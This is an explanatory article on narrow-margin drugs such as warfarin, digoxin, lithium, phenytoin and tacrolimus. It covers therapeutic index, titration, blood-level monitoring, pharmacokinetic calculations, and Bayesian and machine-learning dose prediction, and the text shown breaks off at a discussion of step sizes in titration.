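# Dose titration and blood-level monitoring for narrow-margin drugs, and whether AI can be scaled up the same way

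## What makes a drug narrow-margin, and how its dose is controlled

A narrow-margin drug is one whose harmful dose, or harmful level in the blood, is close to the one that works. Warfarin, which slows blood clotting, is the usual example. Others are lithium, for bipolar disorder; digoxin, for heart conditions; phenytoin, for epilepsy; and tacrolimus, which keeps the immune system from rejecting a transplanted organ. Too little of such a drug leaves the patient at risk of the stroke, seizure or loss of a transplanted kidney it was meant to prevent, while slightly too much can poison them. *Precision Dosing Priority Criteria* (Tyson, Park and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that two and a half times a normal dose of digoxin can kill half of the patients who take it.

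Doctors still use these drugs, but they control the dose by titration, which means changing it in steps according to the patient's response. For many of the drugs, they also use therapeutic drug monitoring, which means measuring the drug's level in the blood to adjust the dose. Doctors can do both without knowing how the drug works.

### Two curves and the gap between them

Pharmacologists use a dose-response curve to describe a drug's effect on a population. They pick an effect that a person either shows or doesn't, give different doses to different groups, and plot the share of people who respond against the dose. The curve is roughly S-shaped, with almost nobody responding at the lowest doses and almost everybody at the highest. A harmful effect has its own curve, which for a useful drug lies further to the right, at higher doses. The dose at which half the people benefit is the median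 effective dose (ED50), and the dose that harms half of them is the median toxic dose (TD50). When the harm is death, the TD50 is called the median lethal dose (LD50), a measure J. W. Trevan proposed in 1927 after injecting 370 mice with cocaine.

The therapeutic index is the ratio of the two midpoints:

TI = TD50 / ED50

UC Davis' *Therapeutic Index*, a teaching page, gives the example of a drug that works at 20 mg and causes harm at 200 mg, so its index is 10. Most drugs have an index of 100 or more, according to Open Education Alberta's *Therapeutic index*. Tyson and colleagues see little need to tailor the dose to the patient when the index is above 10, and report that pharmacologists usually set the cutoff for "narrow" at 2 or 3.

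The therapeutic index compares the midpoints of the dose-response curves, but a doctor wants to help nearly everyone and harm almost no one, which depends on the tails. Deranged Physiology's *Therapeutic index, ED50, TD50 and LD50*, from a study site for intensive-care trainees, describes two imaginary drugs with the same index. One kills about a tenth of patients at the dose that helps half of them (the ED50), and would kill 80% at the dose that helps everyone. The other kills no one at its ED50 but quickly becomes lethal at higher doses. UC Davis offers a stricter measure, the margin of safety, which divides the dose that harms 1% of people by the dose that helps 99% (TD01/ED99).

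A little arithmetic shows how far the two measures can part. Suppose that people's thresholds for benefit and for harm both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread σ. Then

TD01 / ED99 = TI × e^(−4.65σ)

Two drugs with the same index of 10 can have quite different margins of safety, depending on how much people vary. If people are much alike (σ = 0.2, with typical thresholds within about a fifth of the median), the margin is a comfortable 3.9. If they differ a good deal (σ = 0.7, with typical thresholds from half the median to double it), the margin falls to 0.39, and the dose that helps 99% of people also harms about one in six.

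When people are similarly sensitive to a drug, its harm curve is steep. Doubling a dose that harms 1% of them will then harm almost nine in ten, whereas with the wider spread the same doubling harms about one in eleven. So even if a drug with a steep curve has a clear gap between its beneficial and harmful doses, a small dosing error can do severe harm. Some harms don't follow the curve. A minute dose can cause a severe allergic reaction in a susceptible person, while other people never have one however much they take, so the index is meaningless for that kind of harm.

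Much of the difference between patients comes from what the body does with a drug before it acts. Tyson and colleagues report that anywhere from 4% to 89% of a swallowed dose of tacrolimus reaches the bloodstream. Age, weight, kidneys, liver, genes and other medicines all play a part. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, describe a study of 18 healthy volunteers in which the antifungal drug voriconazole raised total exposure to ordinary tacrolimus sixfold. A patient who gets rid of a drug quickly needs a bigger dose to benefit, but can also take a bigger dose before coming to harm. The population's curves for benefit and harm may therefore overlap badly even though each patient has a usable gap between the two. Nobody knows in advance at what dose that gap lies, so doctors titrate to find it.

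### What regulators count as narrow

The US definition comes from a 1977 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on whether different makers' versions of a drug are interchangeable. Under the rule, evidence of a "narrow therapeutic ratio" is a less than twofold difference between the median lethal and median effective doses, or between the minimum toxic and minimum effective concentrations in the blood. The drug's safe and effective use must also require "careful dosage titration and patient monitoring". Liu and colleagues still give the twofold gap as the American definition, though the rule gives it as an example.

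Habet (2021), in *Narrow Therapeutic Index drugs*, finds the numerical definition of little use because laboratories no longer routinely run lethal-dose tests, and companies developing a drug don't normally establish its minimum toxic and minimum effective concentrations. Habet would instead define these drugs as those that cause harm at or near the useful dose and routinely need stepwise titration and measurement.

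The FDA's practice has moved in much the same direction. *Understanding Generic Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, which Jiang presented to health professionals in 2022, gives the agency's working definition as drugs for which small differences in dose or concentration may lead to serious treatment failure or to life-threatening or disabling reactions. Reviewers look for little separation between helpful and toxic doses, serious consequences if the level falls too low, a need for monitoring, variation within one patient of no more than about 30%, and dose changes that are often smaller than 20%. The ratio of toxic to helpful dose is only an estimate, and reviewers consider it alongside the other evidence. Jiang puts it at about 2 for tacrolimus, 2.5 for the epilepsy drug carbamazepine and 2.7 for phenytoin, all of which the FDA classes as narrow. Lamotrigine, another epilepsy drug, has a ratio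 of 10, and the FDA does not class it as narrow. *Pharmacometric Approach To Define Narrow Therapeutic Index (NTI) Drugs*, an FDA-funded study by Dahmane, Gobburu and Ivaturi, proposed a cut-off of 3. Ten of the 13 recognised narrow-margin drugs they examined met it, and the other three fell between 3 and 5.

Countries disagree about which drugs count as narrow-margin. Jiang gives three examples for the European Medicines Agency, all drugs against transplant rejection. Health Canada, which calls them "critical dose drugs", lists nine, including warfarin, lithium and digoxin. Japan's list has 28 entries, including an antibiotic, several blood-pressure drugs and an oestrogen. The European agency has no general definition and, as Liu and colleagues report, decides case by case. Some of this disagreement is local habit, but some arises because a drug's margin depends on what it is used for. Habet's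 example is aspirin. Hardly anyone would call it narrow-margin at the 60 mg a day used to keep blood platelets from clumping, but at the 4 to 6 grams a day that doctors have used for rheumatoid arthritis, the helpful dose is close to the toxic one.

### The control loop

A doctor usually starts with a cautious dose or one that suits a typical patient of the same age, weight and kidney function. American drug labels generally give this starting dose, how to raise it, the maximum dose and any monitoring instructions.

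The doctor then waits before measuring the drug's level in the blood. Each dose adds to what remains of the earlier ones, so the level rises until intake and elimination balance, which is called steady state. A doctor who measures too soon can mistake a rising level for the final one and raise a dose that was already sufficient.

After the wait, the doctor measures the drug's level in the patient's blood and compares it with the target range. If the level is outside that range, the doctor changes the dose, waits and measures again. Even a patient whose level has settled needs an occasional check, because kidneys age and other doctors may prescribe drugs that change the level.

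*The Steps to Therapeutic Drug Monitoring* (Buclin, Thoma and colleagues, 2020) breaks the interpretation of a measured level into questions: whether the level is what one would expect from this dose in a patient like this, whether it is right for the illness, and how the dose should change to bring it closer to the target. The first question needs an answer before the dose is changed, because a surprisingly low level can have several causes. The patient may break the drug down fast, in which case a higher dose is right. But the patient may also have been skipping tablets, or someone may have written down the wrong time for the last one. If a doctor raises the dose of a patient who skips tablets, that patient could overdose once they start taking them properly.

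The worked example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug. A 35-year-old man weighing 90 kg takes 400 mg once a day, and nine hours after a dose his blood contains 845 micrograms per litre. The target is 1,000, and anything from 750 to 1,500 is acceptable. His level is within that range, but the target applies to the trough level, the level just before the next dose, and his level will keep falling for another fifteen hours before then. The calculation combines his measurement with a prediction for a man of his age and size, based on earlier patients' data, and leads to a new dose of 600 mg a day.

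### Measuring the level or measuring the effect

The loop can use measurements of either the drug itself, as with phenytoin, or its effect. For warfarin, doctors time how long a blood sample takes to clot and express the result on a standardised scale, the INR (international normalized ratio). Doctors also adjusted insulin by its effect, using the sugar in the patient's blood or urine. Buclin and colleagues treat insulin as the start of the modern practice in the 1920s.

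Habet explains the choice by how patients differ. If they differ mainly in the blood level that a dose produces, and the level predicts the response, measuring the level removes most of the uncertainty. If they differ mainly in how strongly they respond to a given level, as with warfarin, measuring it helps little. Buclin and colleagues say that a drug's effect is a better guide than its level when the effect is easy to measure and quickly follows a change of dose. Many drugs have no such effect. Phenytoin is given to prevent seizures, so a doctor who waits for one to show that the dose was too low has waited too long. The blood level is then a substitute, and sometimes a poor one. For tacrolimus, several studies link high trough levels to kidney damage, but Tyson and colleagues found conflicting reports on whether low levels are associated with organ rejection, which the drug is meant to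 prevent.

### When monitoring makes sense

Most drugs don't need any of this. Buclin and colleagues gather from earlier work the conditions that make a drug a candidate for blood-level monitoring:

1. Patients differ widely in the level that a standard dose produces, and facts such as kidney function don't predict the difference well. If they did, a dosing formula would do the job.
2. The level is fairly stable within one patient. Otherwise a single sample says little about the following month.
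3. The level has a consistent link to benefit and harm, and the effects reverse when the level changes. Without the link there is no target to aim at. Without reversibility, a cut in the dose comes too late to undo the damage.
4. The margin is narrow relative to the differences between patients. With a wide margin, doctors could simply give everyone a dose high enough for the patient who needs most.
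5. There is no easily measured, quickly responding marker of the effect itself. This is the condition that warfarin fails, because the INR is better than a blood level.
6. Treatment lasts long enough, and matters enough to the patient's condition, to repay the effort.

A narrow-margin drug needs to behave consistently within each patient. Dahmane and colleagues simulated a hypothetical oral drug under 1,000 combinations of margin and variability, with 1,000 virtual patients in each. At a therapeutic index of 3, and with 10% variation between patients, four in five stayed within the target as long as variation within a patient was no more than 35%. When variation between patients rose to 20%, that limit fell to 30%. A drug with a narrow margin and large variation within a patient would be close to unusable, because its level would have changed again by the time the dose was corrected.

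Meeting the conditions makes monitoring plausible but doesn't show that it improves patients' outcomes. Buclin and colleagues, who advocate the practice, concede that it entered medicine largely by trial and error, with few randomised trials to support it.

### Use, measurement and mechanism

Doctors could use this feedback loop only once they had something to measure. For each drug, the table shows when that happened, when medical use began, and when researchers discovered how the drug works. Digitalis is the group of foxglove-derived drugs that includes digoxin.

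| Drug | Medical use began | Usable measurement arrived | Mechanism found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitalis | 1785, with William Withering's account of the foxglove | 1960s: level of digoxin in the blood | 1950s: it blocks the sodium pump in cell membranes |
| Warfarin | 1954, after sale as a rat poison from 1948 | 1950s: prothrombin time, a clotting test | 1970s: it blocks the enzyme that recycles vitamin K |
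| Lithium | 1949, with John Cade's report on mania | 1960s: level of lithium in the blood | Not found |

Doctors measured warfarin's effect to set its dose for about two decades before biochemists worked out its mechanism. They gave digitalis for more than a century and a half with neither a blood test nor an explanation, and then the explanation came before the test. Knowing that digoxin acts on the sodium pump still didn't tell a doctor how much of it was in a particular patient.

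Lithium is the extreme case. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, concludes that its mechanism remains unknown after seven decades of intensive research. The most influential theory held that lithium calms overactive nerve cells by blocking an enzyme they need to recycle inositol, a molecule they use in signalling, and so depleting their supply. Lithium does block the enzyme at the concentrations found in patients' blood. But ebselen, another compound that blocks the enzyme and lowers inositol in the brain, failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests on animals. This result is somewhat more convincing because it came from Belmaker's own laboratory, which had worked on the theory for years.

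A rival theory centres on GSK-3, an enzyme that helps regulate metabolism and switch on genes. Lithium also inhibits this enzyme, but only at the top of the therapeutic range or above, so the inhibition may contribute more to lithium's toxicity than to its benefits. Belmaker acknowledges that there may be no single mechanism. Most drugs act on a particular receptor at tiny concentrations, whereas lithium is a simple ion that works at concentrations high enough to disturb many systems at once. Bipolar disorder may also be several illnesses rather than one.

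Because lithium's mechanism is poorly understood, no laboratory test can pick out the patients it will help, and chemists have no rational starting point for designing a safer version. But doctors can measure the level of lithium in the blood and keep it within a range worked out by experience.

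## From dose to blood level, and from blood level to the next dose

To keep a patient's blood level of a drug within a range, a doctor has to predict the level that a dose will produce, and later work back from a measured level to a better dose. Both calculations depend mainly on clearance, the volume of blood or plasma that the body frees of the drug per unit of time.

### From the dose to the level

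Suppose a patient clears 100 litres a day. When each litre contains 1 mg of the drug, the body removes 100 mg a day, and when each litre contains 2 mg, it removes 200 mg. Removal speeds up as the level rises, until it matches the patient's intake. At that point, steady state,

F × dose / interval = clearance × Css

where Css is the average level and F is the share of the dose that reaches the bloodstream. Rearranging gives the level:

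Css = F × dose / (clearance × interval)

For a drip into a vein, F is 1, so the level is the dose rate divided by the clearance, as *Pharmacokinetics made easy 11 designing dose regimens* presents it.

A drug's average blood level can be within the target range even when the level rises above and falls below that range between doses. Open Education Alberta's *Steady state concentration* describes an antibiotic with a clearance of 50 litres an hour and a target range of 0.6 to 1.2 mg/L. Injecting 100 mg every four hours gives an average of 0.5 mg/L, which is too low. Raising the dose to 170 mg gives an average of 0.85 mg/L, near the middle of the range. But the level is about 1.23 mg/L just after each injection and about 0.55 mg/L just before the next, so each four-hour period includes time above the range and time below it. Giving 85 mg every two hours would produce the same average and keep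 the level between 0.69 and 1.03 mg/L.

The level approaches steady state by halves. With each half-life, the gap between the current level and the final one shrinks by half, so after n half-lives the level has covered

1 − (1/2)^n

of the distance. That comes to 50% after one half-life, 75% after two, 94% after four and 97% after five. A bigger dose raises the final level but, as Pharmacology2000's *Pharmacokinetics* points out, doesn't shorten the wait. Alberta Health Services' *Half-Life and Time to Steady State*, a table for laboratory users, allows five half-lives. For the antibiotic vancomycin that is one or two days, and for tacrolimus three to seven. For teriflunomide, the active form of an arthritis drug, it is anywhere from 20 to 140 days.

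### When a measured level misleads

Those waiting times assume healthy kidneys and a healthy liver. The half-life depends on clearance too:

half-life = 0.693 × volume of distribution / clearance

The volume of distribution is the volume of fluid that would hold all the drug in the body at the level found in the blood. If clearance halves and the volume stays the same, the final level doubles and so does the time needed to reach it. A diagram from ACNP (2000), the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, compares two such patients on the same dose. One has a half-life of one day and a final level of 1 unit, the other a half-life of two days and a final level of 2. The formula above gives their levels along the way:

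| Days of treatment | Normal clearance | Half the clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| Final level | 1.00 | 2.00 |

After one day the two patients' blood levels look almost the same, because the early rise depends on the dose and the volume and hardly at all on clearance. An early sample therefore doesn't show the difference in clearance that the doctor is trying to find. Even on day four, when the usual wait is over, the level in the patient with slower clearance still has a third of its rise to go.

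Doctors sometimes have to take a blood sample before the drug reaches steady state. Amiodarone and perhexiline, two heart drugs that can be severely toxic, may take months to reach it, and the patient could be harmed before then. *What is therapeutic drug monitoring?*, an Australian guide for prescribers, advises adjusting the dose during that time, taking into account that the blood level is still rising. An early sample also makes sense whenever the doctor suspects poisoning.

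The hour of the sample matters as well as the day. Researchers have often set target ranges from trough levels, which vary least from one dose to the next, so a mid-afternoon sample is not comparable with such a range. For about six hours after a dose of digoxin, much of the drug is still moving from the blood into the tissues, and a sample taken then gives a falsely high reading, according to *Therapeutic drug monitoring*, another Australian guide. A doctor who trusts that reading may cut a dose that was right. The level of a drug with a very long half-life, such as the epilepsy drug phenobarbitone, barely changes between doses, so the sample can be taken at any hour. If a patient on lithium or carbamazepine feels ill at a particular time of day, a sample taken then may show a peak that a trough sample would miss.

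A well-timed sample can still mislead, because most laboratories measure all the drug in the plasma, while only the part not attached to proteins acts. Normally a tenth of phenytoin is free, so the usual range of 10 to 20 mg/L corresponds to 1 to 2 mg/L of free drug. In kidney disease the free share may rise to a fifth, and then a total of 5 to 10 mg/L has the same effect. A doctor who doesn't know this may think a total of 7 mg/L is too low and raise the dose of a patient who already has enough.

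Records without this context are hard to interpret, even in large numbers. *Therapeutic drug monitoring of antiepileptic drugs in the West Bank, Palestine* covers 25 years of results from a laboratory network, in which only 31% of phenytoin levels fell within the usual range and 57% were below it. The low levels could be due to widespread underdosing, missed tablets, interrupted supplies, badly timed samples or low blood protein, and the researchers had no data to tell these explanations apart.

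### Digoxin when the kidneys fail

Take a patient on 0.125 mg (125 micrograms) of digoxin a day, who absorbs 70% of each tablet and clears 144 litres a day:

Css = 0.7 × 125 / 144 = 0.6 micrograms per litre, or 0.6 ng/mL

If failing kidneys halve the clearance to 72 litres a day, the same prescription gives a blood level of 1.2 ng/mL, which is above the range cardiologists now aim for in heart failure.

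The level rises slowly. Pharmacology2000 gives digoxin's half-life as about 36 hours, so in this patient it becomes about 72. A day after the clearance falls, the level has risen from 0.6 to only about 0.73. It reaches 0.9 after three days and takes about two weeks to settle close to 1.2. A reassuring result in the first day or two is therefore weak evidence that the level will stay safe.

To correct this, the doctor can halve the dose rate, either by halving the daily dose or by keeping the dose the same and doubling the interval. Open Education Alberta's *Repeated dosing calculations* suggests lengthening the interval for patients with reduced clearance. A 0.125 mg tablet every other day brings the average level back to 0.6. Because the half-life and the interval have both doubled, the level varies no more between doses than it did before the kidneys failed.

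Doctors can predict part of this from a kidney test. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 326 patients aged 90 or over in which estimated kidney function was the main determinant of digoxin clearance. But much of the variation still has to be measured. In another study they describe, of 142 older patients, clearance varied between people by about 32%. If the average patient reaches 0.6 ng/mL, one whose clearance is 32% below average reaches about 0.9 ng/mL on the same dose.

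### Phenytoin and saturable elimination

Doubling the dose of digoxin doubles its blood level. Unbound Medicine's *PHARMACOKINETIC PARAMETERS* notes that most drugs that laboratories measure behave this way and gives phenytoin as the exception. Liver enzymes remove phenytoin, and at the levels patients need, those enzymes are close to their limit.

Two numbers describe the limit. Vmax is the most phenytoin the body can remove in a day, and Km is the blood level at which it removes half that amount. At steady state the daily intake R equals the daily removal:

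R = Vmax × Css / (Km + Css)

Solving for the level gives

Css = Km × R / (Vmax − R)

As the dose approaches Vmax, the denominator approaches zero and the level rises steeply. With a Km of 4 mg/L and a Vmax of 490 mg a day, a patient reaches about 6 mg/L on 300 mg a day, 18 on 400 and 45 on 450. The first increase of 100 mg raises the level from below the target range to near the top of it, and the next 50 mg raises it to more than twice the upper limit.

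These are ordinary textbook values. *Non-Linear Pharmacokinetic Models*, an online course chapter, uses a Vmax of 7 mg per kilogram a day, which is 490 mg for a 70 kg adult, with a Km of 5. Teaching notes from Mustansiriyah University in Baghdad use 500 and 4. Other sources differ enough to matter. *What is meant by non-linear pharmacokinetics?* gives a typical patient a Vmax of 450 and a Km of 5. Blain, Mucklow and colleagues (1981), in *Pharmacokinetics of phenytoin in children*, estimated averages of 8.7 mg per kilogram a day (609 mg at 70 kg) and 9.4 mg/L in 21 adults. Putting each pair into the equation gives these levels, in mg/L:

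| Values used | 300 mg a day | 400 mg a day | 450 mg a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vmax 490, Km 4 | 6 | 18 | 45 |
| Vmax 450, Km 5 (*What is meant by non-linear pharmacokinetics?*) | 10 | 40 | No steady state |
| Vmax 609, Km 9.4 (Blain and colleagues) | 9 | 18 | 27 |

A patient with a Vmax of 450 mg who takes 450 mg a day never reaches steady state, because the body can't remove the drug as fast as it comes in. The level rises for as long as treatment lasts. The first and third patients in the table both have a level of 18 on 400 mg. A doctor couldn't tell from a single blood test that another 50 mg would raise one of them to 27 and the other to 45.

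The equation also shows that a 1% change in dose changes the level by Vmax / (Vmax − R) per cent. For the patient in the first row, that is 2.6% at 300 mg a day, 5.4% at 400 and 12% at 450. A slightly stronger tablet, or another medicine that slows the enzymes a little, can therefore matter with this drug, though it would hardly matter with most.

Saturation also lengthens the wait. In Mustansiriyah University's example, clearance falls from 36 to 21 litres a day as the level rises from 10 to 20 mg/L, and the half-life increases from 1 day to 1.7. The wait grows sharply as the daily dose approaches Vmax. For a patient with a Vmax of 490 mg a day, a Km of 4 mg/L and a volume of distribution of 50 litres, reaching 90% of the final level takes about 5 days on 300 mg a day, 19 days on 400 mg and three months on 450 mg. If the doctor raises this patient's daily dose from 400 to 450 mg, the level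 is about 23 mg/L after one week and 27 mg/L after two. A doctor could mistake either figure for a modest overshoot, although the level is still rising towards 45 mg/L.

According to teaching material from the University of Aberdeen, a prescriber gets no immediate sign that the enzymes have saturated, and unless someone is tracking the blood level, the first sign is harm. The doctor can then only stop the drug and wait. In this example, the level would take about three days to fall from 45 to 20.

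### From the level back to the dose

Where clearance is constant, correcting a dose is simple:

new dose = old dose × target level / measured level

This is how the dose of Open Education Alberta's antibiotic went from 100 to 170 mg. The rule assumes that the measured level is the patient's true level, so any error in the measurement carries over into the new dose.

The proportional rule overcorrects with phenytoin. *Non-Linear Pharmacokinetic Models* starts with an 80 kg patient, for whom the textbook values give a dose of 420 mg a day to reach 15 mg/L. Suppose the level settles at 20 mg/L. The proportional rule would cut the dose by a quarter, to 315 mg. But if this patient's Km is the textbook 5 mg/L, a level of 20 on 420 mg means that the Vmax is 525 mg a day, and the dose that gives 15 is 394 mg, a cut of only 6%. On 315 mg the level would drop to 7.5, leaving the patient with too little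 protection against seizures.

That calculation uses a Km measured in other people. With steady-state levels on two different doses, the doctor can work out the patient's own Km and Vmax. In a training problem from the Association for Laboratory Medicine, a British professional body, a patient has levels of 4.1 mg/L on 150 mg a day and 7.5 mg/L on 200 mg. After allowing for the fact that the salt in the capsules is 92% phenytoin, these levels give a Km of about 5 mg/L and a Vmax of about 308 mg a day. The predicted level on 250 mg a day is 15 mg/L, compared with 9.4 mg/L if the level rose in proportion to the dose. On 300 mg a day, the predicted level is 44 mg/L.

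Blain and colleagues tested the approach in their adults and 40 children. They estimated each person's Vmax and Km, predicted the level after a dose change, and found that the predicted and measured levels correlated strongly. But a correlation doesn't show how large the individual errors were, and near the limit even a small error in Vmax is dangerous.

A nomogram is a chart of calculations already worked out for a standard dose and a typical patient, so the doctor doesn't have to do the algebra. Doctors use one for aminoglycosides, a family of antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. They take a blood sample 6 to 14 hours after a once-daily dose, find the point on the chart where the hour meets the measured level, and read off the dosing instruction. The chart is quick and hard to misuse, but it doesn't apply to a sample taken at four hours, and it makes no adjustment for a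 patient who differs much from the typical one. *Therapeutic drug monitoring* describes a more individual method that uses two samples from the same dosing interval to calculate the patient's total exposure.

Many doctors use none of these methods. *Evaluation of drug prescribing patterns and therapeutic drug monitoring practice* (Lee, Yoon and Jang, 2022) reviewed 14 years of records at two Korean hospitals that offer a formal dosing service. At one hospital, laboratories measured phenytoin about 7,000 times, and the service gave 1,818 consultations. The other measured lithium more than 13,000 times, with no consultations. For these drugs, doctors mostly looked at the level and used their judgement.

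### Bayesian dosing

Bayesian dosing combines data from other patients with information about the person being treated. The proportional rule uses no data from other patients, and a nomogram makes only limited use of information about the individual. The Bayesian method starts with a population model, which predicts the blood level for someone of the patient's age, weight and kidney function and estimates how much real patients' levels vary around that prediction. It then shifts the prediction towards the patient's measured level, by an amount that depends on how reliable each is.

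A simplified version shows the weighing. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale,

ln(estimate) = w × ln(measured) + (1 − w) × ln(predicted)

w = σp² / (σp² + σm²)

where σp is the spread between patients and σm is the error in the measurement. Say the model predicts 0.6 ng/mL for a digoxin patient and the laboratory finds 1.0. With a spread of 32% between patients and a measurement error of 15%, w is 0.82 and the best estimate is 0.91. If nobody is sure when the patient took the last tablet, the error might be 40%. Then w falls to 0.39 and the estimate to 0.73. To get back to 0.6, the proportional rule would cut the dose by 40% in both cases. The Bayesian estimate calls for a cut of about a third with the good sample and less than a fifth with the doubtful one.

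Real programs apply the same weighing to the patient's clearance and volume of distribution, which lets them reconstruct the whole curve between doses. Buclin and colleagues trace the approach to Lewis Sheiner at the University of California, San Francisco, who began work on it in the late 1960s to improve patients' dosing. He and Stuart Beal later developed NONMEM from it, and the program became the drug industry's standard tool for population models. Such models can be built without special experiments. *Steady-State Pharmacokinetics of Phenytoin from Routinely Collected Patient Data* used NONMEM to estimate Vmax and Km from 780 routine measurements in 322 patients in Japan, England and Germany.

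The imatinib patient whom Buclin and colleagues describe shows why the reconstructed curve is useful. He was taking 400 mg, and nine hours after a dose his level was 845 micrograms per litre. Applying the proportional rule to that level, with the target of 1,000, would give a new dose of 473 mg, or 500 mg in tablets. The program instead estimates how far the level will have fallen by the twenty-fourth hour, then predicts the trough for doses that 100 mg and 400 mg tablets allow. At 600 mg the predicted trough is close to the target, with most of its margin of error inside the accepted range. If the level rises in proportion to the dose, the trough on 400 mg would have been about 670, well below the accepted minimum of 750.

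The clinic no longer has to take blood just before the next dose, which is convenient for outpatients, but someone still has to record when the patient took the last tablet and when the nurse drew the blood. Buclin and colleagues remark that these details can be harder to obtain than the sample. Each further measurement narrows the estimate, but the patient's own day-to-day variation limits how narrow it can get. The program's estimate can also be precise but wrong. Imatinib binds to a blood protein that is abnormally abundant in some patients, and in them a high total level doesn't mean a high active level. Four members of Buclin's team are helping to develop a commercial dosing program, so their enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat.

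Bayesian methods seem to bring more patients into range. Liu and colleagues report a Swiss hospital study of intravenous phenytoin in which 63.6% of levels were in range with scheduled sampling and Bayesian forecasting, against 34.0% with conventional dosing. The study was retrospective, and scheduled sampling may explain part of the difference. In a randomised trial in kidney transplant recipients, model-based tacrolimus dosing got more patients to the target level early on but didn't significantly improve clinical outcomes.

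### Dose prediction by machine learning

Bayesian dosing needs equations for how the body handles the drug. Machine-learning programs can instead search past patients' records for patterns that connect age, weight, genes, laboratory results and earlier doses with the dose or level that followed. Interest has grown quickly, but three recent reviews show that little of the work follows patients forward in time: *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?* (Alaqab, Alfaqeeh and colleagues, 2026), *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) and *Analytical Models to Optimize Tacrolimus Dosing in Solid Organ Transplantation* (Amooei, Biyani and colleagues, 2026).

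| Review | Drugs | Studies | Retrospective | Tested on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaqab and colleagues | Mostly warfarin and tacrolimus | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Fülöp and colleagues | Warfarin | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Amooei and colleagues | Tacrolimus | 115 | 101 | 10 |

The warfarin reviews share several studies, so adding their counts together would count those studies more than once. Most of the tacrolimus models are conventional pharmacokinetic ones, although 10 of the 50 studies published after 2020 used machine learning.

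In a retrospective study, nobody takes the dose the program recommends. Researchers compare the program's figure with the dose doctors eventually settled on or the level the laboratory found. A small error shows that the program can reproduce what happened, but not that patients would have done better by following it.

Reported accuracy also varies widely. Among the warfarin programs that Alaqab and colleagues list, one developed with 413 Chinese patients came within 20% of the actual dose 94% of the time. Another, developed with 10,362 patients, did so 34% of the time. Fülöp and colleagues suspect that the best scores come from small, uniform groups of patients, and they describe a program that outperformed physicians only at the hospital where researchers developed it. Its average error there was 1.0 mg a day, against 1.3 for the physicians. On outside data, both had an average error of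 1.8 mg. A few programs do stay accurate on outside data. Liu and colleagues cite one that forecast the next day's INR from four days of records. On another hospital's data, it was slightly more accurate than medical experts, at 84.0% compared with 81.9%.

After a Canadian team introduced a warfarin program for heart-surgery patients, the share who left hospital with an INR in range rose from 47.5% to 61.1%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of potential clinical usefulness. But Fülöp and colleagues report that these percentages represent 305 of 641 patients before the program and only 11 of 18 after, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

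Comparisons with the older methods are often unfair too. *Machine Learning for Valproic Acid Therapy*, a review of 11 studies of an epilepsy drug, notes that the competing models were generally built from different datasets. A program trained on one hospital's patients has an advantage on that hospital's patients over a population model built somewhere else.

It is fairer to compare methods both before and after blood levels are available. Liu and colleagues describe such a comparison in patients with sepsis who were receiving vancomycin. Before a level had been measured, a hybrid of machine learning and a population model predicted best. After a measurement, the plain Bayesian method did best, with an average error of 13%, compared with 29% for the hybrid, 34% for machine learning and 68% for the population model. Genetic testing for tacrolimus follows a similar pattern. Patients with a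 certain variant of the CYP3A5 gene need a higher dose, but several of the studies that Amooei and colleagues review found that the gene test adds less as trough levels accumulate. Those levels show how fast the patient clears the drug, so doctors have less need for the genetic explanation.

Machine learning may therefore be most useful for the first dose, or for patients with few measurements. Combining it with pharmacokinetic equations looks promising. *Mechanism‐informed machine learning for individualized tacrolimus dose adjustment* describes such programs, which were trained at the University of Michigan and tested without retraining on 164 kidney recipients from another database. Their average error was 1.7 ng/mL, compared with 2.2 for a population model, but that is still about a quarter of the patients' average trough of 6.7 ng/mL.

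Prospective evidence is limited. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* describes a randomised trial of 62 patients in which algorithm-guided tacrolimus dosing reduced deviations from the target range. For warfarin, only three of Fülöp and colleagues' 14 studies reported safety outcomes, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

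## Choosing the first dose and the size and spacing of the steps

Even a well-predicted dose is a guess about one patient based on other patients' records, so doctors often start below it and work upwards. The maxim for this, "start low, go slow", comes from prescribing for older people. *Pharmacologic Treatment of Hypertension in Older Adults* says guidelines have traditionally applied it to blood-pressure drugs in very old or frail patients. The doctor starts one drug at its lowest dose and raises it slowly, then adds a second drug at its lowest dose, and so on.

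### Why older patients start low

Older kidneys and livers clear many drugs more slowly. Tyson and colleagues add that older patients are also more sensitive to some drugs, such as anticoagulants and drugs that depress brain activity. A kidney test gives some warning of slow clearance, but sensitivity often shows only once the patient takes the drug. Trials are a poor guide because many excluded such patients, as *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults* points out. The same review argues that frailty leaves less margin between a mild warning sign and a severe outcome. For example, a dizzy spell that would not harm a fitter person can make a frail patient fall and break a hip.

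Slow clearance also lengthens the half-life, so the blood level takes longer to settle after each step. A doctor who keeps to the usual spacing may raise an older patient's dose while the level is still rising from the last increase.

The body also needs time to get used to some drugs. The hypertension review cites a large study in which the odds of a serious fall were 36% higher just after patients started a blood-pressure drug. The risk also rose after doctors increased the dose or added another type of drug, but none of these associations lasted beyond 15 days. Patients' bodies may have adapted, though some who felt faint may have stopped taking the tablets.

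*The EU(7)-PIM list*, a European list of drugs that are risky for older people, gives dosing schedules. For ropinirole, a Parkinson's drug, the patient starts on 0.25 mg three times a day. The daily total rises each week to 3 mg, then by up to 1.5 mg a week to a maximum of 24 mg. A patient who needs the maximum reaches it after about 17 weeks, at 32 times the starting dose.

### How big a step, and how long to wait

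Suppose a drug starts to harm a patient at twice the lowest dose that works for them. If the doctor doubles a dose that is just short of working, the new dose is just short of harmful. A bigger step could go straight from too little to too much. Each step therefore has to multiply the dose by less than the ratio of the patient's lowest harmful dose to their lowest effective dose.

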